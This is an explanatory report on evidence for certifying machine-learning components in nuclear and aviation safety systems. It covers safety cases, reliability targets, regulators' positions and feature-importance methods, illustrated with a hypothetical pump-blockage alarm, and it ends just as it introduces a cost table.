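# Explanations, feature importance and training-data coverage as evidence for certifying AI in nuclear and other safety-critical systems

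## What must be shown before a safety-critical system is approved, and why is that hard for machine learning?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment. Reactor protection systems and aircraft flight controls are standard examples. In most countries, an authority must accept evidence that such a system is reliable enough for its intended use before it can enter service.

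Engineers now want to use machine learning in some safety-critical systems. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the usual evidence for software is poorly suited to it. Developers have therefore offered other evidence: explanations of how the model turns its inputs into an output, scores for how much each input matters, and measures of how well the training examples cover the conditions the model will meet. Whether an assessor should accept any of this evidence depends on what approval normally requires.

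### Approval and the safety case

Certification is an authority's formal approval of a system for a stated purpose. The nuclear industry more often speaks of licensing, in which the operator holds a licence for the plant and must satisfy the regulator about the systems installed there. Qualification is the narrower task of demonstrating, with documentation, that one component, tool or method is fit for a specified use. Qualifying a pressure sensor does not certify the protection system that uses it, but the qualification records become part of the evidence for certifying that system.

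The evidence goes into a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. Because the claim is tied to that context, an argument that holds for a cooling pump in a temperate river may fail for the same pump on a tropical coast.

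In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, which includes regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, describes how such an argument works. A claim is a statement that people can show to be true or false, such as "the system shuts the valve within two seconds". Evidence is facts or data, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The task force wants evidence about the product, the process that produced it and the competence of the people involved. It requires the safety case to address evidence against a claim, and each item of evidence to connect logically to a particular claim. A chart of important inputs with no claim attached would not meet that last condition.

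### Reliability targets

In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand distinguishes two requirements that every safety function must meet. The first specifies what the function must do, such as open a relief valve above a set pressure, and the second specifies the required probability that it does so.

For a function that waits for a rare event, engineers express the second requirement as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when it is needed. A value of 10⁻³ means an average of one failure in a thousand demands. A function that runs continuously has no separate demands to count, so engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, divides both measures into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The table lists these bands, which also appear in Engineers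 Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The numbers in the two columns are nearly the same once failures per hour are converted to failures per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁵ failures per hour is roughly 0.09 per year.

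The reliability target for a system comes from an analysis of the whole plant. If a fault occurs once in ten years and the plant can tolerate the resulting damage at most once in ten thousand years, the protection against that fault may fail at most once in a thousand demands. Aviation uses a similar method. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European airworthiness text, divides an overall allowance of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour equally among the failure conditions that would prevent safe flight and landing. Each receives 10⁻⁹, which implies about a hundred such conditions.

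These figures are hard to apply to software. Engineers can collect statistics on how often valves wear out, but software doesn't wear out; it fails when particular inputs trigger a mistake in the program. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guidance for its inspectors, the lowest failure probability anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴ per demand, and supporting that claim by testing alone would take tens of thousands of failure-free runs. ONR also expects a robust justification for any claim much better than 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in ten demands.

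Civil aviation has gone further and kept failure probabilities out of its software rules. The industry applies numerical targets only to hardware, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Software receives a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must look for and correct mistakes. The more severe the possible consequences of a failure, the higher the level. So in both industries, much of the trust in software rests on how people built and checked it.

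### How engineers justify conventional software

A simple requirement might be that the pump must stop if flow stays below a set limit for five seconds. A designer assigns this requirement to a module of the program, and a programmer writes the lines that compare the flow with the limit and count the seconds. A tester then holds the flow just under the limit for four seconds, and again for six, and checks that the pump stops only in the second run. Anyone can trace the requirement to its code and tests, or trace a line of code back to the requirement that explains why it exists, and a line that no requirement explains is suspect.

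The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires developers to check the output of each phase against its input, and to keep records that link every result to its requirement. ONR divides the justification into two legs. The first, production excellence, covers the quality of specification, design, coding and testing. The second is independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the supplier's team examine the finished product, often with tools that analyse the source code without running it. If the examiners find many faults, ONR treats them as grounds to doubt the production process as well as faults to repair.

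Testers also need to know when they have tested enough, and one way to judge is to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Statement coverage requires every statement to have run, and decision coverage requires every branching point to have gone each way. The most demanding of the common measures is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If an alarm should sound only when flow is low and the pump is running, three tests are enough: both conditions true, then each one false in turn. A decision with four conditions has sixteen combinations, but five well-chosen tests may be enough.

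*DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis*, by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, states that the aviation software standard DO-178C calls for one or more of these measures, depending on the assurance level. NASA regards full MC/DC coverage as necessary for safety-critical code. These measures can reveal code that the tests never reached, but not a requirement that everybody forgot, because no code was written for it.

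Testing has another weakness even for ordinary programs. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that testers of a digital system cannot interpolate between the cases they have tried. A steel beam that carries five tonnes and ten tonnes will also carry seven, but a program that works for two inputs may fail for one between them. Engineers can make up for this in conventional software because they can also read the design and the code.

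### What changes when a model learns from data

Most of the models that nuclear operators are considering are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect examples and label each one with the output they want. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, step by step to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Developers monitor progress on validation data set aside for that purpose, then measure final performance on separate test data not used in training. In most safety proposals, the weights then stay fixed. If the model kept learning in service, its owner would have to show that every possible later version was safe too.

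Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for ONR, describes how this affects the chain from requirement to test, beginning with problems in the requirement. "Detect people in the image" is a reasonable requirement, but it does not specify the right output for every possible image, and nobody can write one that does. Adelard points out that if somebody could, an ordinary program would probably do the job. The labelled examples therefore become the working specification, and any gaps or labelling errors in them become part of it.

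The next links also fail. In a conventional program, a few identifiable lines implement the five-second rule. In a neural network, a common type of model built from layers of simple calculations, no weight corresponds to a requirement, and most weights take part in the response to most inputs. Code coverage stops being useful for the same reason. The code that runs the network is largely a loop of multiplications and additions, and a single input of any kind can execute nearly all of it, so high coverage is very little evidence that the network has been well tested.

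Machine-learning models are also harder to fix than conventional software. A programmer who finds a wrong limit changes one line and retests what depends on it, whereas a model's developer has to change the data or training method and retrain, which alters behaviour across all inputs, including those the old model handled correctly. Adelard considers the effect of such a change infeasible to predict for all but the simplest models, so it expects all tests to be repeated each time.

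An assessor is then left largely with black-box testing, which checks outputs for given inputs without examining how the system works. Adelard notes that a model's output often varies erratically between neighbouring inputs, so good results at two points don't show that the model performs well between them. Conventional digital systems have a milder form of this problem, but the larger change is that assessors have lost the other evidence they used alongside testing. Explanations attract developers because they seem to offer a way to read the system's workings again.

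The break is worse for some kinds of AI than for others. Many of the problems Lee and colleagues describe concern large generative models. For example, developers may discover a model's abilities only after training, or an outside supplier may make updates that the system's owner cannot control. A small model with fixed weights and one narrow task avoids most of these problems, but it still has no complete specification.

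### The pump example

A hypothetical model illustrates the difficulty. It reads four signals from a pump line (flow, inlet temperature, vibration and motor current) and raises one alarm when the line is becoming blocked. Its developers trained it on several years of plant records in which engineers had labelled each period as normal or blocking.

If the model has four input signals and each can take a hundred values, there are a hundred million combinations. A computer could run the model on all of them in a short time, but that would only show what the model does. To test whether its outputs are correct, engineers would have to know for each combination whether there should be an alarm, and if they knew that, they could store the answers in a table and would not need the model. If the model reads the last minute of each signal instead of the current value, there are too many combinations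 to run.

Each input signal to the model is a feature. The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. In this example, it might be inlet water between 4 and 28 °C and flow between 40 and 100 per cent of normal, with all four sensors working correctly. The safety case does not cover the model's behaviour outside this domain, although the model may still behave well there.

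Feature importance is a score for how much a feature contributes to the model's output or accuracy. Here it would show which of the four signals drives the alarm, and how strongly. Suppose that weed clogs this plant's intake mainly in summer. Warm water and blockages then occur together in the records, so the trained model may rely on inlet temperature to raise the alarm. A high score for temperature would alert the assessor to that possibility.

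An explanation has the more ambitious aim of showing whether the model raises the alarm because of the pattern a blockage produces, such as falling flow with rising vibration, or because of something that merely accompanied past blockages. Two properties affect whether it succeeds. Interpretability is how well people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. An explanation can be easy to understand but unfaithful, such as a chart that attributes the alarm to falling flow when the model's calculation depended on temperature.

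The scope of an explanation also matters. An engineer who asks why an alarm sounded at three o'clock this morning may receive a score for each signal at that moment (a score for a single output is also called an attribution). These scores can help the engineer decide how to respond to that alarm. Certification, however, requires an account of the whole model, because it concerns whenever the alarm sounds or stays silent in future. Even a thousand explanations of single outputs are only a sample, and the assessor has to ask how the developers chose them.

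The third kind of evidence is data coverage, the share of the operational design domain, by a stated measure, that a data set contains. If the developers divide temperature and flow into ten bands each, and 83 of the hundred resulting cells hold at least one record, coverage on that measure is 83 per cent. For the pump, the question is whether the training records include blockages at the temperatures and flows it will meet. The 83 per cent figure does not establish this, because a cell counts as covered even if all its records are of normal running.

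Representativeness, unlike coverage, depends on how closely the frequencies of conditions in the data match those in operation. A data set with one record in every cell would have full coverage but be very unrepresentative. Data that accurately reflected an ordinary year would be representative, but might include no winter blockage.

The reason frequencies matter shows in the definition of failure that Pai uses. A model with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so it is not random in the way that a worn relay is. Chance enters with the inputs. The probability of failure is the sum, over all inputs, of how often each input occurs, counting only those that the model gets wrong:

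P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of input x, and 1(x) is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. For failure on demand, the sum runs over real blockages. Suppose the pump model misses 20 per cent of blockages in cold water and 0.1 per cent of the rest. If 1 per cent of blockages happen in cold water, it misses about 0.003 of them overall, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the true share is 10 per cent, it misses about 0.021, which is in the SIL 1 band, even though the model and any explanation of it are unchanged.

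A reliability target also refers to that figure, but none of the questions about the pump directly addresses it. An assessor could learn that the alarm depends mostly on flow and vibration, and that the records cover every season, and still not know how many blockages the model will miss.

### Advice and protection

How much this matters depends on what the plant does with the alarm. If the alarm is advisory, a separate low-flow trip (an automatic shutdown) still protects the pump, and the model gives the operators earlier notice. A missed blockage then leads to some lost time, and a false alarm leads to an inspection. But if a safety function depends on the model, the probability of failure on demand applies to the alarm. This could happen because a blockage can do harm before the trip reacts and the safety case relies on the alarm to prevent that harm.

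Pai analyses a neural network that detects No Entry signs in the view from a taxiing aircraft. The network could alert the pilots or trigger the brakes, but Pai considers only the alert. Because the pilots' own lookout remains the main protection, loss of the alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The target is less strict for this advisory use, but the machine-learning component must still stay within 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, after the analysis divides the allowance among the possible causes and assumes two such signs per flight.

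Putting a person between the model and the plant is not enough to make a use advisory. Adelard observes that human supervision works only if the operator can recognise when to step in and can then reach a safe state in time. If the alarm is the operator's only sign of a blockage, the operator cannot tell when the model has missed one. A model's role can also change over time. If the pump alarm performs well for two years and the plant therefore cuts back its manual inspections, safety may come to depend on a model that the regulator saw only as an aid.

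## What do regulators and standards now ask for?

Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada still judge machine learning mainly by rules that predate it. The European Union and its aviation authority have written rules for AI, but most do not yet apply. An operator who wants to install the pump alarm today would therefore find plenty of advice but few firm requirements.

The weight of a demand depends on the kind of document it appears in. A regulation binds everyone it covers. A regulatory guide describes a method that the regulator's staff will accept, but an applicant may propose a different one if it satisfies the regulation. Principles papers and consultants' reports are not binding, but they often show what an assessor is likely to ask.

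### The US gap assessment

In June 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to check whether its regulations and guides could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute carried out the assessment and reported in October 2024. According to an NRC web page updated in November 2026, the institute reviewed more than 500 regulatory guides and found the existing framework "generally sufficient", though clarification or further guidance might help in some areas.

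According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the analysts asked whether an operator could use AI within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it covered how a reviewer should evaluate the result. They found possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

| Gap category | Possible problem in the existing guides |
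|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | They assume that a person acts where an AI system might |
| Special computations | They give reviewers too little help in judging calculations made with AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | Their lists of systems to test may leave out AI |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | They protect people in the control room, but an autonomous plant may need advice on protecting equipment |
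| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | They assume that people carry out the checks (the largest category) |
| Software for safety-related applications | They suit software in general, but AI may need additional guidance |
| Radiation safety support | They reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | They leave unclear what operators must learn, and when they should take over |

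Most of these gaps concern who performs a task. The categories on computations and software bear more directly on evidence. In these categories, the regulations seldom prescribe a method of calculation, which leaves applicants a good deal of freedom. However, they call for physics-based models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (how well a metal resists the growth of a crack). A model that had only learned patterns from data would probably not qualify for these uses, however well its developers could explain it.

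The Southwest Research Institute asked whether developers have enough good-quality data and whether the data represent the range of conditions and plant states. It also wanted fail-safe designs to identify inputs very different from those used in development, and to stop errors from spreading. A standard check compares a model's error on data set aside for verification with its error on the training data. The institute wanted practitioners to recommend further checks, and the pump example shows why they are needed. If the plant records contain no winter blockages, neither the training data nor the verification data will contain any, and the two errors may agree closely even though the model has not been tested on winter blockages.

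### From gaps to guidance

An NRC working group then considered what to do, and *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) presented its position at a public workshop in September 2025. The institute had made six recommendations. Four called for new guidance on data quality; systematic testing and documentation that cover rare events; fail-safe design and detection in safety systems; and the testing and documentation of computations and predictions. These four topics do not include explanation of the model. The other two recommendations were to examine other federal agencies' work and to run a pilot programme.

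The group discussed nine options and preferred five, which ranged from a desk guide for NRC staff to a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It gave low priority to writing new regulations, revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards for AI, and making no changes. Dennis recommended a phased approach in which each subject area would choose the form of guidance that suits it, starting with areas where AI is already likely to affect regulated work. For example, inspectors might need a desk guide, but that would not help someone developing a cyber security plan.

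This work has started in one area close to the pump example, equipment monitoring. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) lists a "potential framework" that NRC staff are developing for plans that use machine learning to monitor passive components, which work without moving parts. The framework covers levels of autonomy, reliability and explainability. The NRC treats explanation as a subject for review here, but only in unfinished work on one class of equipment.

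Iyengar also described a graded approach, published in February 2026, for deciding how closely to examine a monitoring method. Reviewers consider how much the component matters to plant risk, what the method does (describe, diagnose or predict), what would follow if it failed, and whether the technology is proven or new. They would therefore examine the pump alarm more closely on a pump that cools safety equipment than on one that supplies a workshop, even if the model, its explanations and its training data were identical.

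The binding rules in this area apply to the equipment. NRC regulations require plants to monitor whether their maintenance is effective, and to test certain components in service under an engineering code. A machine-learning monitor becomes a regulatory matter when an operator wants to use it to meet one of these requirements. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), which summarises the event where Iyengar spoke, suggests that operators may soon make such requests. TerraPower, which aims to have a reactor in Wyoming online in 2030, said there that it intends to use continuous monitoring to meet two industry codes. The NRC said that what it learned would support future research and guidance "as needed".

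By November 2026 the NRC's terminology for AI had changed more visibly than its requirements. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Both terms refer to the same technologies and systems, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page. The page lists three accomplishments, none of which is guidance for licensees: a steering committee, a workshop and the September 2025 *AI Strategic Plan* for the agency's own adoption of AI. National laboratories and NRC staff have also carried out a trial review of a machine-learning monitor, and the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* shows a draft report on it in March 2026.

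### Shared principles in Canada, Britain and the United States

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers the technical problem in more detail. A disclaimer states that the document is neither requirements nor guidance. The regulators also warn that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may not accept a similar one.

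The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. If a failure could seriously affect safety but people have time to verify the outputs before acting on them, they expect a robust process for verifying each one. If there is no time, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the harm. The pump alarm's category depends on whether the low-flow trip can protect the pump without the alarm.

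The regulators also give an example of harm from a system that seems unimportant. An AI system analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which causes more reactor shutdowns and places extra demands on the reactor's protection system. An assessor who looked only at the turbine software would miss this effect.

The regulators consider it "not currently feasible to transparently interpret" how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and can usually tell when one malfunctions, but many AI systems offer no comparable logic to learn. The regulators suggest dividing a large system into smaller modules with defined functions, so that people can trace a fault to its source. This would make the system easier to examine, but it would not explain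 what happens inside each module.

Under the principles on data, developers should specify what data they need and verify that it is adequate, taking account of bias, uncertainty and artefacts (features that come from how people collected the data). After deployment, operators should watch for drift, in which the original data no longer represents current conditions. The same problem can arise when a model is used in a new location. The regulators give the example of a vision system that detects fires in an auxiliary building, and ask developers to consider the new conditions before anyone uses it in a room with safety equipment.

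The three regulators' most important statement, made in 2024, was that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that testing alone could not give significant assurance of an AI system's safety. Yet ONR, one of the three, tells its inspectors to expect a justified failure probability for a computer-based safety system. The regulators' solution is to get the required reliability from the surrounding design. Conventional equipment can limit the AI's actions, or an independent system can deal with the consequences when it fails.

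### The British regulator's commissioned report

Adelard's March 2026 report for ONR develops this position. It is a consultant's report, so it adds no duties to those in the existing British system. Adelard expects AI components to have the same two legs of justification as other computer-based systems: production excellence and independent confidence-building measures.

Adelard finds problems with both. Production excellence usually means showing that developers followed accepted standards, but AI methods change so quickly that any account of good practice may soon be out of date. Even a settled standard might not help much, because developers of most machine-learning models cannot find and remove faults phase by phase.

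On the second leg, independent examiners can still analyse the code that runs a model and prove, for instance, that it will not crash. But they can often do only black-box testing on the trained model itself, and Adelard considers it very unlikely that this testing alone could provide the necessary confidence.

It therefore recommends that engineers analyse the hazards of what it calls the AI-modulated system, meaning the AI component and the equipment and people around it, before they concentrate on the model. For the pump line, this means first asking what happens if the alarm stays silent, which other instruments would reveal the blockage, and how long the operators would have. The answers may show that the plant can tolerate an unreliable alarm. If it cannot, no description of the model's inputs would make the design acceptable.

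Adelard also recommends treating the model's errors as random. Strictly they are not, but nobody can list in advance all the inputs that cause them. Engineers have well-established methods for handling random failures, but many of these trace a system failure back to the failure of a particular part, and Adelard notes that AI components lack this traceability.

In this approach, explanations are mainly meant to help operators. If operators are expected to step in, the interface must let them question the system's reasoning, the data behind it and the way it presents results. Adelard acknowledges that this can be hard when the system uses large amounts of data. It wants training data to represent both the types of case in the task and their frequency, and it sets out principles for justifying a data set. Its proposed research topics include what should count as an AI failure, which suggests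 that the field is far from an agreed test.

### Aviation

Aviation has more detailed proposals. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment on the trustworthiness of AI, and invited comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general provisions to the rules for specific areas of aviation. The notice is not binding. Even after adoption, EASA's acceptable means of compliance are one recognised way to meet a rule, and applicants may propose another.

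The proposal builds on EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which distinguishes between the explanations different audiences need. Developers, certification staff and accident investigators need to understand how the model came to behave as it does, while a pilot needs a clear explanation that is relevant to the task and arrives in time to use. For the pump alarm, a two-page analysis of the model's inputs might satisfy an investigator but would be useless to an operator with thirty seconds to decide.

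EASA also asks for both completeness, its term for adequate data coverage, and representativeness. In the concept paper, a data set is complete if it "sufficiently" covers the operational design domain, where "sufficiently" refers to data quality requirements that the applicant writes. The applicant must show that the data meet these requirements, and the authority then has to judge whether the requirements were strict enough.

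In 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE, the industry bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, were still drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that contain machine learning. The standard is voluntary, so it would carry regulatory weight only if authorities recognised it as a means of compliance.

### European law and general standards

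The EU's AI Act (2024) is a binding regulation whose strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including safety components used in managing and operating the electricity supply. A machine-learning model that protects a pump at a European power station could be high-risk, while one that helps schedule maintenance might not be.

Three of its articles bear on explanations and data:

- Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also consider the particular setting in which people will use the system.
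- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps to explain an output.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The provider must declare the accuracy and how it was measured.

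In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act leaves aviation products to aviation legislation, which must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. This is one reason for EASA's proposal.

International standards bodies have also published documents that any industry can use. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) connects AI with functional safety, the discipline behind the safety integrity levels. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It sorts AI technologies by whether developers can meet existing safety standards, can do so only with additional measures, or cannot do so by any known means. It also discusses transparency and explainability as properties that affect risk. Its committee has been preparing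 a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is to contain requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it give the data set its own life cycle, with requirements, design, verification and maintenance, and assemble the results into an assurance argument. A nuclear operator could copy this method but would have to justify it to the nuclear regulator, because the document was written for vehicles and has no legal force of its own.

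### Requirements without thresholds

These texts all say that data should suit the intended use, and several also call for explanations suited to the people who need them. They are much less specific about how good either must be. The AI Act relies on the words "sufficiently" and "appropriate". EASA leaves applicants to set the level of completeness in their data requirements, and the three nuclear regulators give no figure for adequate data. Neither the Act nor EASA's concept paper sets a minimum score for an explanation's faithfulness.

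Numerical limits such as the SIL bands apply to the safety function, and no agreed rule converts a coverage percentage or an explanation into a probability of failure. The developers of the pump alarm could declare a coverage target of 80 per cent and meet it with their 83 per cent, but this would not help show that the alarm meets a SIL.

Leaving the thresholds out is defensible, because a coverage figure depends on how finely the developers divide the conditions. If they replaced ten bands each for temperature and flow with five, the same records would fill a larger share of the cells, and coverage would rise without any new measurements. A fixed threshold of 90 per cent would reward them for choosing the coarser grid. A suitable threshold would also differ between a pump and an aircraft, and between an advisory alarm and a shutdown system.

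This flexibility creates difficulties for both applicants and assessors. Dennis observed that without guidance neither can easily judge whether a submission is complete, and recommended that they meet early and share draft reports before a formal application. For the pump alarm, they would need to agree on which conditions the data must cover, how finely to divide those conditions, and what the explanations are supposed to prove. An agreement with one regulator on these points would not bind other regulators.

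## How is feature importance calculated, and what can an assessor learn from it?

Regulators ask for explanations but let developers choose the method, and developers often supply a chart of feature importance. Several calculations are called feature importance, so an assessor who sees a value of 0.5 for flow needs to know which one produced it.

Permutation importance and Sobol indices describe a model's behaviour over a whole set of inputs. Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME each describe a single output. Only permutation importance normally uses the correct answers, so the other four show what drives the output whether or not it is right.

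### Permutation importance

To find how much the pump model depends on inlet temperature, its developers first measure its error on a set of labelled records. They then shuffle the temperature column, so that each record receives a temperature from some other record while its flow, vibration, motor current and label stay the same. They run the model again and compare the errors:

Iⱼ = Lⱼ − L

Here L is the original error and Lⱼ is the error with feature j shuffled. If shuffling temperature raises the error from 2 to 9 per cent, temperature has an importance of 7 percentage points. Because each shuffle is random, developers usually average the results of several. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls this quantity "model reliance" and also allows the ratio Lⱼ/L, which would be 4.5 here.

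The shuffling test leaves the model unchanged. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) contrasts it with another common procedure, in which developers remove a feature, train a second model without it and compare the two. The two tests can give quite different results. If motor current carries much of the same information as flow, a model trained without flow may do almost as well, even though the original model fails badly when its flow readings are wrong. An assessor needs the shuffling test because it examines the particular set of weights to be approved. A designer deciding whether to install a flow sensor needs the retraining test instead.

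### Shapley values and SHAP

Suppose the pump alarm sounds with a score of 0.90, when the average score is 0.10. An engineer may want to know how much each signal contributed to the difference. This is hard to determine when signals act together, because the effect of adding one signal depends on which other signals the model already has.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it jointly. For a model, the features are the players. Leaving vibration and temperature aside, suppose the score is 0.10 with neither signal known, 0.50 with flow alone, 0.30 with motor current alone and 0.90 with both. (To treat a signal as unknown, the program typically fills it in with values from a background set of records and averages the scores.) The calculation adds the signals in every possible order:

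| Order | Added by flow | Added by motor current |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, then current | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Current, then flow | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Flow receives 0.50 and motor current 0.30, which sum to the rise of 0.80. For n features, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is what feature i adds to that score. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

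Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on this idea. They proved that, among explanations that add up feature contributions, only one has three desirable properties, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the contributions add up to the model's output, missingness means that a missing feature is given a score of zero, and consistency means that a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof is about how to divide up a score, so it doesn't show that the feature with the largest share caused the blockage, or that the alarm was correct.

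Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Four signals have 16 sets, but thirty have more than a billion. Kernel SHAP therefore samples the sets and estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear model. It assumes that the features are independent. Tree SHAP is a faster version for models built from decision trees. For neural networks with very large inputs, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, prefer gradient-based SHAP, which they report can handle hundreds of millions of points in a fluid flow.

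### Integrated gradients

A neural network's gradient for an input measures how quickly the output changes when that input changes slightly. The gradient at the moment of an alarm may not identify the input that caused it. For example, if falling flow has already brought the network's output score close to its maximum, a further fall will barely change the score, so the gradient for flow will be near zero even though falling flow set off the alarm.

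Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of a signal, and ends at the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at perhaps a hundred points along the path. The attributions then add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness.

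For the pump, let a and b measure how far flow and motor current have moved from their normal values, with 0 meaning normal and 1 meaning the reading at the alarm. One function that gives the four scores above is:

F = 0.10 + 0.40a + 0.20b + 0.20ab

The gradient for flow is 0.40 + 0.20b, which averages 0.50 because b rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path. The gradient for current, 0.20 + 0.20a, averages 0.30, so the two methods agree. If the last term were 0.20ab² instead, the four scores and the Shapley values would stay the same, but integrated gradients would give about 0.47 to flow and 0.33 to current. Each method's values would still sum to 0.80. The results would differ because Shapley values depend here only on the four combinations of known and unknown signals, while integrated gradients also depend on how the model behaves between those combinations.

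The scores also depend on the baseline. For images, developers often use a black picture. Setting all four pump signals to zero would describe a stopped pump in freezing water, so normal running is a more sensible baseline. But if that baseline has the same inlet temperature as the alarm record, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero and temperature gets no attribution, however strongly the model depends on it. An assessor should ask for the baseline along with the scores.

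The original paper also claimed that its method was unique in certain respects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later researchers found counterexamples, and they give new sets of conditions, each satisfied only by this method. Any claim that an attribution method is "the only correct one" depends on such conditions, and an applicant should be able to state and defend them.

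### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the model with a simple formula that is accurate only near one input. The program creates a few thousand variations of the alarm record, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to those closest to the original. It then fits a linear formula g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ by choosing the coefficients that minimise:

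Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's score for a variation z, and π(z) is the weight given to that variation. The full method also favours formulas with few terms, so that people can read them.

With the first pump function above and a narrow neighbourhood, LIME gives flow a coefficient of about 0.60 and motor current about 0.40. These are slopes, so if flow recovered a tenth of the way to normal, the score would fall by about 0.06. The coefficients sum to 1.00 instead of the 0.80 rise in the score. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that LIME's values, unlike Shapley values, are not guaranteed to add up to the whole effect. LIME suits an operator who wants to know which signal must recover to clear the alarm. The coefficients depend on the width of the neighbourhood, so developers should also report the width they chose.

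### Sobol indices

Engineers had a similar problem with computer simulations long before they used neural networks. A simulation of a cooling circuit may have dozens of uncertain inputs, and they need to know which ones account for most of the uncertainty in the result. Variance-based sensitivity analysis answers this with indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

Sᵢ = Var( E(Y | Xᵢ) ) / Var(Y)

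To calculate the index for flow, an engineer fixes flow at one value, averages the output over all values of the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of flow. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the output. A total-effect index also includes flow's effects in combination with other inputs.

If a and b in the first pump function vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, flow accounts for about 73 per cent of the variance, motor current for 26 per cent, and the two acting together for the remaining 1 per cent. The standard calculation assumes independent inputs, which is often reasonable for the uncertain constants in a simulation but less so for sensors on the same pump. The result also depends on the range given to each input. A signal that hardly varies within the chosen range gets a low index, even if the output would change sharply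 outside that range.

The table shows what each method would cost for the full pump model with four signals. The settings are illustrative.

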